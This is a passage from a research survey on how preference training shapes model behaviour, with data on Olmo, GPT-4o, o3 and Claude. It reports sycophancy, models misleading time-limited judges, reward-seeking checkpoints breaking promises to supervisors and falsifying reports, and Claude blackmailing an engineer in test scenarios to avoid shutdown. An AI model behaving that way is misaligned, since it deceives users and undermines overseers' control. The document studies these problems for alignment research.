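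They then rescaled the scores to lie between −1 and 1 and averaged them. A low average usually means that a few examples account for most of the change. The average was only 0.021 for the effect of SFT on truthfulness in the largest Pythia model. They also picked out comparisons that looked harmful to a human reader, and the scores mostly matched their judgment. This suggests that a developer might repair a dataset by deleting a small part of it, which they call pruning. But they did not delete the examples and retrain, so their experiment doesn't show that pruning works.

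Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, has since tried this on OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. During DPO, the model had started to comply with certain harmful requests that it used to refuse. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes how Goodfire found the preference pairs responsible using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. Removing those pairs and retraining significantly reduced the harmful behavior.

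It may be possible to find such problems before training. In Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging*, predictions from the preference data alone accounted for about 90% of the variation in what the model learned from DPO. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, by Sun, Conmy and Engels, also predicted shifts in a model's values from the data, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between the predicted and actual shifts. These methods can find changes that nobody thought to test for. For example, Ai2 reports that preference training made Olmo more willing to fulfil requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish.

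Pruning has also failed in important cases. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that removing up to 60,000 flagged examples from Olmo 3's preference data had little effect on sycophancy, although the same method worked on other behaviors. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (Rosser and Lee) found that filtering SFT data had very little effect on most of the targeted behaviors, such as telling users that their feelings are valid, but refusal was an exception.

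There are at least two possible reasons. First, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) argues that the effect of one example is spread so thinly over a large model's weights that gradient methods struggle to detect it. Second, a model can pick up traits from the model that wrote its training answers, even when a filter has removed the answers that display those traits. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* attributes most of two unwanted behaviors in a version of Gemini to this transfer.

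On this evidence, pruning works better on behavior that depends on a recognizable group of prompts, such as harmful requests, than on a tendency that runs through much of the data. If the Pythia models learned from thousands of ordinary helpful answers to agree with users, deleting the worst few answers would probably not have fixed their stereotype scores.

### What happens in newer models

Later measurements support Li and colleagues' general finding that training can improve one property while damaging another, but most of their specific results have not held in later studies. None of these studies repeats all five tests before and after preference training, so the comparison relies on separate studies of open models whose developers publish a copy of the model after each training stage.

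SFT now produces most of the improvement in harm avoidance. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, sent harmful requests to successive versions of Olmo 3 7B. On one set of requests, the share of unsafe answers fell from 39.0% before post-training to 3.0% after SFT, then rose during DPO and was 3.9% in the final model. On a second set, it fell from 35.4% to 4.8% after SFT, then rose to 9.8% in the final model. Olmo's developers put safety examples in the training data, which probably explains why SFT helped here.

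*Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' own report, shows what DPO changed. The table gives the percentage of cases that the Instruct models handled correctly:

| Test | Size | After SFT | After DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 7B | 87.7 | 94.3 | 94.9 |
| | 32B | 90.5 | 93.9 | 96.0 |
| Disguised harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | 7B | 80.9 | 72.5 | 69.1 |
| | 32B | 83.5 | 51.5 | 60.5 |
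| Harmless requests that resemble them (WildJailbreak) | 7B | 88.1 | 96.4 | 98.0 |
| | 32B | 86.9 | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| Questions that invite a stereotype (BBQ) | 7B | 74.3 | 75.5 | 79.0 |
| | 32B | 85.5 | 86.1 | 86.7 |

DPO made both models better at refusing ordinary harmful requests and less likely to refuse harmless ones, but also less likely to refuse harmful requests that were disguised. Of the 2,000 disguised requests, the 32B model refused about 1,670 before DPO and 1,030 after. It answered about 217 of the 250 harmless requests before DPO and 249 after. A developer who tested only ordinary harmful requests and harmless ones would have concluded that DPO was a clear success.

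Sun and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the 7B model, whose safety-related values rose during SFT and fell during DPO. The cause seems to be the preference data more than DPO itself. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) reports that the 32B Instruct model developed a bias toward harmless options during DPO. A related model, Olmo 3 32B Think, did not develop this bias, and its preference pairs contrast strong and weak reasoning instead of chat answers. The step that gave the Instruct model this bias also made it refuse fewer disguised harmful requests.

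Later tests have not reproduced the large rise in stereotyping that Li and colleagues found. Olmo 3's accuracy on stereotype questions changed little during DPO. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) scored OLMo 2 1B on pairs of more and less stereotyped sentences, and the score was 0.591 after SFT and 0.599 after DPO. Neither test uses yes-or-no answers, so both results are consistent with the idea that Li and colleagues' score partly measured a tendency to answer "yes". However, the models and data also differ.

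Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, used stereotyped statements from the same collection as Li and colleagues. The newer instruction-tuned models they tested gave stereotyped responses only about 5% of the time under neutral instructions. They did not test those models before preference training, but the figure shows that a model can go through modern post-training without agreeing with most stereotypes. Subtler bias may be harder to remove. *Aligning to What?* (2025) found that covert biases persisted under every preference-training method it tested, and that SFT beforehand made them more resistant to change.

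Truthfulness has gone the other way on the same benchmark. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of 7- and 8-billion-weight models from five families. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from the base models to the released ones, by up to 17 percentage points. But post-training also made the models more likely to abandon a correct answer when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". The base models mostly kept their answers, while the released models gave up between 6% and 52% of even the answers they had held most firmly. The problem was already present after SFT, and DPO then made it worse in OLMo 2 but reduced it in Tülu 3, another open model. A model can therefore score higher on a truthfulness test and still tell the parent that antibiotics cure flu if the parent objects to its first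 answer.

The privacy results come closest to replicating the original result, but only for some kinds of request. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) tested Apertus, an open Swiss model. The system prompt contained three invented personal records and a rule to disclose each one only to the person it concerned. Some requests asked for another person's details directly. Others gave a wrong detail, such as a false social security number, and asked the model to correct it.

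The 8B model leaked data on 71% of the correction requests after SFT, 82% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and 97% after DPO. Its leak rate on direct requests stayed fairly stable, while the 70B model's fell from 32% to 4% after DPO. Li and colleagues tested only direct requests, and the 70B Apertus model would look much safer on that kind of test after preference training. But the released version still leaked data on 95% of the correction requests.

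Developers often continue training after the preference stage, which can change the results again. Kini and colleagues compared instruction-tuned models with versions trained further to reason step by step. Training to imitate written-out reasoning raised the average toxicity score from 17.7% to 41.9%. Learning from a stronger reasoning model cut privacy leaks from 22.4% to 5.1% when the prompt included examples of refusing, but raised the rate of stereotyped responses from 4.9% to 10.5%. None of this training targeted toxicity, privacy or stereotypes, and a developer who tested those properties only before the reasoning training would have missed all three changes.

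## Why raters' approval can reward false or agreeable answers

The small models that Li and colleagues trained became more likely to agree with stereotyped statements, and later open models often abandoned correct answers when a user objected. Both behaviors are forms of sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. One likely cause is raters' preference for agreeable answers. Even a slight preference can be enough, because the training objective turns small differences in approval into large differences in behavior.

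### How a small preference becomes a large one

Take one prompt, such as the parent's message about antibiotics, and write $\pi(y)$ for the probability that the trained model gives answer $y$. The RLHF objective, including its KL penalty, is then

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big].$$

To find the $\pi$ that makes $J$ as large as possible, define a distribution that reweights the starting model's answers by their rewards:

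$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this definition for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta \log \big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting that into $J$ leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $J$ is largest when $\pi = \pi^*$. This proves the reweighting rule stated earlier for the ideal trained model.

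The factor $Z$ cancels when we compare two answers. Let $a$ be an agreeable false answer and $c$ a correction, and let $q$ be the share of raters' choices that go to $a$. A reward model that fits these choices exactly gives $a$ a lead of $\log\big(q/(1-q)\big)$ points. The odds of $a$ against $c$, meaning the probability of one divided by the probability of the other, become

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(c)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c)} \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

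If raters prefer the agreeable answer 60 to 40, its lead is $\log 1.5 = 0.405$ points. With $\beta = 0.1$, its odds rise by a factor of $1.5^{10}$, or about 58. A model that started out giving it 20% of the time, and the correction 80% of the time, ends up giving it about 94% of the time. If raters prefer the correction 60 to 40, the same arithmetic takes the agreeable answer from 20% down to 0.4%. The objective itself has no bias toward agreement, and it amplifies whichever answer raters favor:

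| Raters' choices for the agreeable answer | Final share with β = 1 | Final share with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27% | 94% |
| 52% | 21% | 36% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 40% | 14% | 0.4% |

With the weaker penalty, a split of 52 to 48 nearly doubles the agreeable answer's share, though a developer could easily mistake a split that small for noise.

A real model can word each kind of answer in many ways, and the wordings earn different rewards. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, extend the result to that case. Let $p$ be the share of agreeing answers before training, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the averages of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ over the agreeing and the correcting answers. Training then changes the share of agreeing answers by

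$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the model nearly always gives the same kind of answer, so a model that reliably answers correctly has some protection. Shapira and colleagues say this effectively eliminates the amplification, but a weak KL penalty can overcome that protection. With the 60-40 split and $\beta = 0.1$, an agreeable answer that the model initially gave once in a thousand times would still rise to about 5% of answers.

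The formula also shows why a reward model's average scores can mislead. Suppose every correction scores 1 point, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth is so warm and persuasive that it scores 2. Corrections then average 1 point and agreeing answers average 0.2. If 20% of answers agree at the start, training with a strong penalty ($\beta = 1$) lowers this rate of sycophancy to 13%. Training with the same reward model but a weaker penalty ($\beta = 0.1$) raises it to 99.8%, because the exponential gives the few top-scoring answers almost all the weight.

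### Do raters prefer agreement to truth?

According to Shapira and colleagues, a 2023 study of human preference data by Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. This doesn't mean that agreement usually beat truth, because raters can reward both, and the stronger preference decides which answer wins.

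Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters lean toward agreement. A rater may prefer the answer that feels more supportive, even without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater may share the belief and sincerely pick the false answer as true, as someone who thinks antibiotics cure flu would with the parent's question. Neither reason requires raters to favor one side of a debate. Raters could reward agreement with users who think a tax is too high and also with users who think it's too low, so balancing the opinions in the prompts wouldn't remove the bias.

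To measure how often reward models score agreement above truth, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and the corrections scored higher on the rest. A developer who trained on these scores would therefore reward the user's error on about a third of such questions.

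The researchers then tested whether these scores predict behavior, using best-of-$N$ selection, in which a model writes $N$ answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. A larger $N$ therefore means stronger selection for reward. As $N$ grew, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on prompts where corrections had scored higher. This is good evidence for the mechanism because the same procedure moved behavior in opposite directions, as the theory predicts. A model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its SFT version across all the prompts. The estimate of 30% to 40% is less certain because the researchers instructed a model to agree or to correct, and its answers may differ from those it would give without those instructions.

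*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy because a choice between two answers loses much of what the rater cares about but preserves the simple pattern of agreement with the user. More data from the same raters would indeed only measure their bias more precisely. But the results from Shapira and colleagues don't support the idea that pairwise comparison always favors agreement, since most of their prompts showed a bias against agreement. DPO's opposite effects on sycophancy in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 also count against it. Raters' preferences seem to matter more than the format in which they express them.

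Raters can also reward falsehoods while trying to reward the truth. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this on question answering and programming, with human judges who had limited time. After RLHF, the model's wrong answers convinced the judges more often, because it had learned to exploit weaknesses in how people check its work. The reward model scores such answers the same way it scores flattery, so an answer that wins 60% of comparisons gets the same 0.405-point lead whether raters liked its tone or missed its error.

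### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, according to the company's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Besides flattering users, the updated model endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged rash actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this raised safety concerns, including about mental health, and began withdrawing the update three days later.

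OpenAI said in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). One fault was the weight it gave to users' thumbs-up ratings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). A thumbs-up records how a user feels about an answer on first reading it. The parent might well give a thumbs-up to a message confirming the antibiotic plan, and the model would get no correction three days later when the child was no better.

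The person who clicks thumbs-up has usually written the prompt too, so the rater shares any misconception in it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models than having independent people rate the answers. The GPT-4o episode fits the conjecture but can't confirm it. A proper test would compare two models that differ only in who rated their training answers, and Shapira and colleagues did not run one. OpenAI's explanation is plausible for the same reason as the theory, but it was made after the fact and doesn't include an estimate of how much of the change came from the ratings.

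### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning might also teach a model something more general than "users like agreement". The model could learn to work out what its grader rewards, whether that grader is a person or a program, and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. A model can seek reward without reward hacking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that could cheat to pass some software tests but doesn't because it expects a grader to notice. Such a model might cheat if it came to believe the grader wouldn't notice.

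As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike. To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed about their graders. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader rewarded one option while another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, wanted the opposite. In a second set, these preferences were swapped. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on each set and gave both copies the same tasks. If the model follows the grader, each copy should favor the option it believes the grader rewards.

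The documents had to describe two opposed parties because models tended to assume that everyone wanted the same thing. In early trials with documents about EU law alone, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership reasoned that the leadership must support the law. Putting the beliefs into documents instead of the prompt made the model less likely to disbelieve them or recognize a test. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or the leadership. It identified the right party in most cases but did poorly on three of four evaluations for the user-pleasing model, where the results slightly favored the grader over users.

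They then applied it to four checkpoints (saved stages) of a reinforcement learning run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The main tests covered coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, where neither option is better and the model has little other reason to change. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints more strongly favored the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the gap between them changed much less. The trend was clear on short programming problems but mixed on longer agentic ones, and the researchers don't know why.

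One of their tests bears directly on honesty. The model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then can complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

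If the late checkpoint had followed the leadership, its two figures would have been reversed. The difference between the conditions grew from 16 percentage points to 78, and a second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The differences are more informative than the individual rates, since both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the early checkpoint well below its original level, probably because they all drew attention to honesty.

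Someone who read only a model's written reasoning would miss some of this behavior. On tests designed to bring it out, two of the o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. Training that rewards cheating also seems to strengthen the tendency. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preferred coding style by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version trained to reward hack shifted by 86. The increase was much smaller for the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, from 2 points to 15.

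The result may not hold for other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports applying the same method to Olmo 3 before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and not finding the effect. This was a course project, but its code and outputs are public, as are the open model's checkpoints. The o3 findings therefore show that one large training run increased reward-seeking, not that every run does. The percentages also don't describe the o3 that the public used, because the o3 checkpoints studied had no safety training.

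The variety of the training tasks might explain some of the difference between runs. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking. In a run of 10,000 training episodes split evenly between two kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind has about 5,000 chances to earn reward. With 100 kinds, it has about 100, while trying to work out what the grader wants can earn reward in all 10,000.

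*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end of training if the tasks are diverse enough. This would be a problem for developers, who often add variety to keep models from learning narrow tricks. The theory doesn't establish how strong the effect is in a particular commercial model, and the failed replication on Olmo 3 is a reason to measure it case by case.

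### Whose approval should count?

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues, in their 2025 critique of "helpful, honest, harmless", argue that feedback would have problems even with careful raters. The three goals conflict, so someone has to decide which to prioritize. For example, a warm, humanlike assistant may be pleasant to use but can also mislead people about what they are talking to. Collecting preferences doesn't settle whose values should decide such conflicts, and in their view neither does using a model as the rater. They want developers to treat feedback as one part of a wider design that includes institutions and political choices.

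The arithmetic of preference training gives this argument some support. A 60-40 split could mean that every rater is slightly torn, or that 60% of raters firmly hold one value and 40% firmly hold another. A single reward model learns the same 0.405-point gap in both cases. If the two answers start out equally likely and $\beta = 0.1$, the trained model gives the majority's answer 98% of the time, even if two in five raters reject it and nobody decided to discount their preferences.

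The critique applies best to questions where informed people disagree, such as how bluntly a model should deliver bad news. It applies less to whether antibiotics kill the flu virus, because the parent's belief is false whatever values a rater reasonably holds. Developers make some value choices openly when they write instructions for raters, as OpenAI did when it told InstructGPT's labelers to put helpfulness first during training. This gives critics something specific to object to, though it doesn't make the choice legitimate. An alternative to feedback would need some way to make the same choices, and calling for better institutions doesn't yet specify one.

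### Changing what earns approval

If raters' mistakes cause the problem, the obvious remedy is better-informed raters, though not all of them need to be experts. Suppose that uninformed raters choose the agreeable false answer 60% of the time, while informed raters always choose the correction. Once more than one rater in six is informed, most choices favor the correction, and training then amplifies truthful answers instead. This is only a prediction from the model, and it assumes that informed raters never make mistakes. Shapira and colleagues propose independent raters as one way to weaken the bias, but they did not train a model with them.

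An AI critic could point out errors to human raters or take their place. Before anyone chose between the answers to the parent's question, it might note that antibiotics do not act on viruses. Shapira and colleagues see their analysis as support for feedback from explicit rules or other models, because such feedback need not inherit the raters' biases, but they did not test this either. A critic that made the same mistakes as the raters would add little, and a reward-seeking model could learn to satisfy the critic as it had learned to satisfy people.

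A developer can also keep the human ratings and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

$$\lambda = \max\Big(0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big).$$

In the 60-40 example, this penalty is 0.405 points, equal to the lead that raters gave the agreeable answer. The model would then still give that answer 20% of the time, as it did before training, so the penalty prevents training from increasing sycophancy but doesn't remove the sycophancy that was already there. Papadatos and Freedman earlier found that a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-$N$ selection, but Shapira and colleagues have not tested their minimal version. Both versions need a reliable detector of agreement, which is hard to build when a user only hints at a belief or an answer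 endorses it by omission. Training may also teach the model to agree with the user in ways the detector misses.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* provides the most direct test of rewarding checked facts. In one experiment, it replaced the learned reward with a perfect one, given only when the model's answer to a question was correct or its program passed every test. Correctness went up, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the reward did not encourage good explanations, so judges often found them unconvincing and said they were unsure. Checking the facts removed the incentive to persuade people of wrong answers, but it also left people less able to recognize the right ones. For example, a parent who gets a correct but poorly explained answer advising against antibiotics may still give them to the child.

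Rewarding only correct answers can also encourage a model to guess, and many requests have no answer that a program can check. Some developers therefore reward broader qualities, or reward candor about mistakes separately. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained models with reinforcement learning on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk. Scores improved on more than 80% of over 50 benchmarks, which is encouraging evidence that rewarding good conduct can have benefits beyond the training examples. But a reward-seeking model that had learned what such benchmarks measure would also improve on them, so the scores would be stronger evidence alongside a test like the one Højmark and colleagues used on o3.

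## Training with separate rewards, limits and written rules

When a reward model gives each answer a single score, a developer can't directly decide how much risk to accept in exchange for a more helpful answer. Scoring each property separately lets the developer decide this, but they must then choose how to combine the scores.

Suppose a model could answer the parent who wants an antibiotic dose in three ways. Answer A works out the dose, so it scores 1 for helpfulness (doing what the parent asked) and 0 for safety. Answer B is a bare refusal, which scores 0 and 1. Answer C withholds the dose but explains how a pharmacist would work one out. It scores 0.45 on both, because it gives only part of what the parent wanted and might still encourage them to try. The best strategy depends on how the developer combines the scores:

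| How the developer combines the scores | Best strategy |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum, with more weight on helpfulness | Always A |
| Weighted sum, with more weight on safety | Always B |
| Most helpful answer with a safety score of at least 0.4 | Always C |
| Most helpful mixture with an average safety score of at least 0.4 | A 60% of the time, B 40% |
| Helpfulness multiplied by safety | Always C |

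### Weighted sums

The simplest method multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k w_k\, r_k(x,y)\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $r_k$ is the score for property $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. If helpfulness has weight $w$ and safety has weight $1-w$, then A scores $w$, B scores $1-w$ and C always scores 0.45. Since $w$ and $1-w$ can't both be below 0.5, no weighting ever picks C. Moving $w$ from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the winner from a bare refusal to a dangerous dose.

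C loses because alternating between A and B would average 0.5 on both properties. A compromise that scored 0.55 on both would win at equal weights. However, the KL penalty stops the model from committing fully to the top-scoring answer. With equal weights, $\beta = 0.1$ and three answers that start out equally likely, the ideal model still gives C 23% of the time. With $\beta = 0.01$, that falls to 0.3%.

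### A limit on harm

A developer can instead maximize helpfulness while keeping harm below a limit. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers label an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, then rank the answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model $r$ on the helpfulness rankings, and a cost model $c$ on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. Rankings determine only the differences between scores, but a limit also requires a fixed boundary between harmless and harmful answers. The researchers used the labels to set that boundary at zero, training the cost model to give harmful answers positive scores and harmless answers negative ones.

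The ideal objective would apply the limit to every answer:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x,y) \le 0 \ \text{ for every answer.}$$

A safety floor of 0.4 on every answer to the parent has this form. It rules out A, and C then beats B on helpfulness. But reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead, requiring $\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] + d \le 0$. A larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. They enforced it by solving

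$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; -\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] + d\Big).$$

The number $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, sets the strength of the penalty for harm. Training alternates between improving the model with $\lambda$ fixed and adjusting $\lambda$, which rises while average harm is above the limit and falls while it is below.

With an average safety floor of 0.4 in the example, A is worth 1 and B is worth $\lambda$. While $\lambda$ is below 1, the model moves toward A, average safety drops below the floor and $\lambda$ rises. Once $\lambda$ is above 1, the model moves toward B and $\lambda$ falls. As a result, $\lambda$ hovers around 1, where A and B are each worth 1 and C is worth only 0.9. Giving A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time meets the floor exactly. Alternating evenly between A and B would also meet it, but half the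 answers would be unsafe.

Adjusting the multiplier therefore sets a suitable weight automatically, but it can't lead to an answer that no fixed weight would favor. Defining the cost differently can solve this. If each answer with a safety score below 0.4 has a cost of 1 and every other answer has a cost of 0, limiting the average cost to 0.02 allows at most 2% unsafe answers, and C is the best choice for the rest.

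Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, an early open model, in three rounds. The share of harmful answers on their own test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. In comparisons by human judges, the model's Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, the final model would beat the original in about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and about 80% on harmlessness.

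The limit doesn't explain all of the improvement, because from the second round the researchers also added prompts that had broken the model's safeguards. Two narrower comparisons are more informative. Workers agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on harmlessness when they judged the two separately, against 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. The researchers also tried seven fixed weights on harm, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one property but worsened the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adjustable multiplier. Since some fixed weight should match the multiplier in theory, the multiplier's advantage may come from reaching a value between the weights they tried, or from changing during training.

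Later methods are meant to enforce the limit more reliably. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee the trained model will meet the limit, and proposes a version that should meet it with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a successor called RAD that constrains the whole distribution of costs, which could catch very harmful answers even when the average cost is low.

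### Checklists and multiplied scores

A developer can also turn a written policy into a checklist. At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, found that models judge narrow questions, such as whether an answer contains an apology, more accurately than they rate an answer against a long policy. They therefore used the reward

$$R(x,y) = r_{\text{help}}(x,y) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(x,y),$$

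where $r_{\text{help}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Most of the $\phi_i$ are a grading model's estimates of the probability that a statement about the answer is true, for example that it refuses or that it criticizes the user.

The researchers fitted the weights so that an answer preferred under the policy scores at least one point higher than a worse one. If the helpfulness model gives the answer with the antibiotic dose 3 points and a polite refusal 1 point, the rules must score the refusal at least 3 points higher. A rule can also be all-or-nothing, so that it works as a limit on each answer. For example, subtracting 1 from the helpfulness score of any answer with a safety score below 0.4 lowers A from 1 to 0, and C wins with 0.45.

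This method needs little human labeling. The researchers labeled 518 answers to tune the grader's instructions, and models generated the comparisons for fitting the weights, with four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. Without the rules, the helpfulness model failed to separate ideal refusals from judgmental ones or from answers with forbidden content. Adding the rules put these answers in the right order. Average accuracy on the statements was 94% for the largest grader but only 44% for the smallest, so a reward built on the smallest would have passed many of the grader's mistakes on to the model.

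In 2025 OpenAI changed what the reward was for. Its earlier safety training mostly taught models when to refuse, so success depended on guessing the user's intent. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, scored the answer instead, on helpfulness $h$ and safety $s$ from 0 to 1, and used the product as the reward:

$$r = h \cdot s.$$

A and B both score zero, while C scores about 0.2. Alternating between A and B also earns nothing, because the reward applies to each answer separately. The product still allows trade-offs rather than setting a strict limit, so an answer with $h = 1$ and $s = 0.6$ scores higher than one with $h = 0.5$ and $s = 1$.

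Yuan and colleagues also counted indirect help, such as a clear reason for refusing or a safer alternative. If B explained how to keep the child comfortable, much as most pharmacists would, its helpfulness might rise to 0.6 with no loss of safety, and it would easily beat C.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two models that differed only in their safety training, one using the new method and the other trained to refuse. Human reviewers compared their answers to prompts about illicit behavior. They rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The new model's share of clearly unsafe answers was a third lower. An automated grader found that it gave slightly more unsafe answers to malicious requests for illicit help, though the researchers think these extra failures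 were probably less severe.

The human comparison is better evidence than the automated helpfulness scores, which rose by more than one point out of four on malicious requests. A bare refusal got the lowest score under the automated rubric, so a model trained to explain its refusals was bound to score higher. OpenAI says in the GPT-5 system card that it used the method for those models, and it still tested GPT-6 Astra for safe completions.

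### Teaching the model the rules

Constitutional AI uses written principles only to produce training data. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach a reasoning model the rules themselves. Developers first train it to be helpful, without safety data. They then show a model a safety specification $s$ and a prompt $x$, and collect its reasoning $z$ and answer $y$. After filtering out poor examples, they remove the specification and train on what remains:

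$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z, y \mid x)\big], \qquad (z,y) \sim \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, s).$$

The specification appears in the reasoning but not in the prompt, so the model has to learn to recall the relevant rule and apply it. Reinforcement learning follows, with a reward model that has access to the rules.

OpenAI reported that o1, a model trained this way, resisted more jailbreaks and refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time. We can't tell from that comparison how much of the improvement came from the safety method and how much from o1's stronger reasoning. Yuan and colleagues kept the method's supervised stage but used different kinds of answer, and they added their product reward in reinforcement learning.

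*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) says that the constitution "plays a crucial role in our training process". The best evidence on how to use it comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which describes work to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from doing things like blackmailing an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down.

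The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. The misalignment rate, averaged over three tests, fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, it fell to about 3%. A much smaller dataset, in which a user faced a dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice, reduced it to about 1%. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%.

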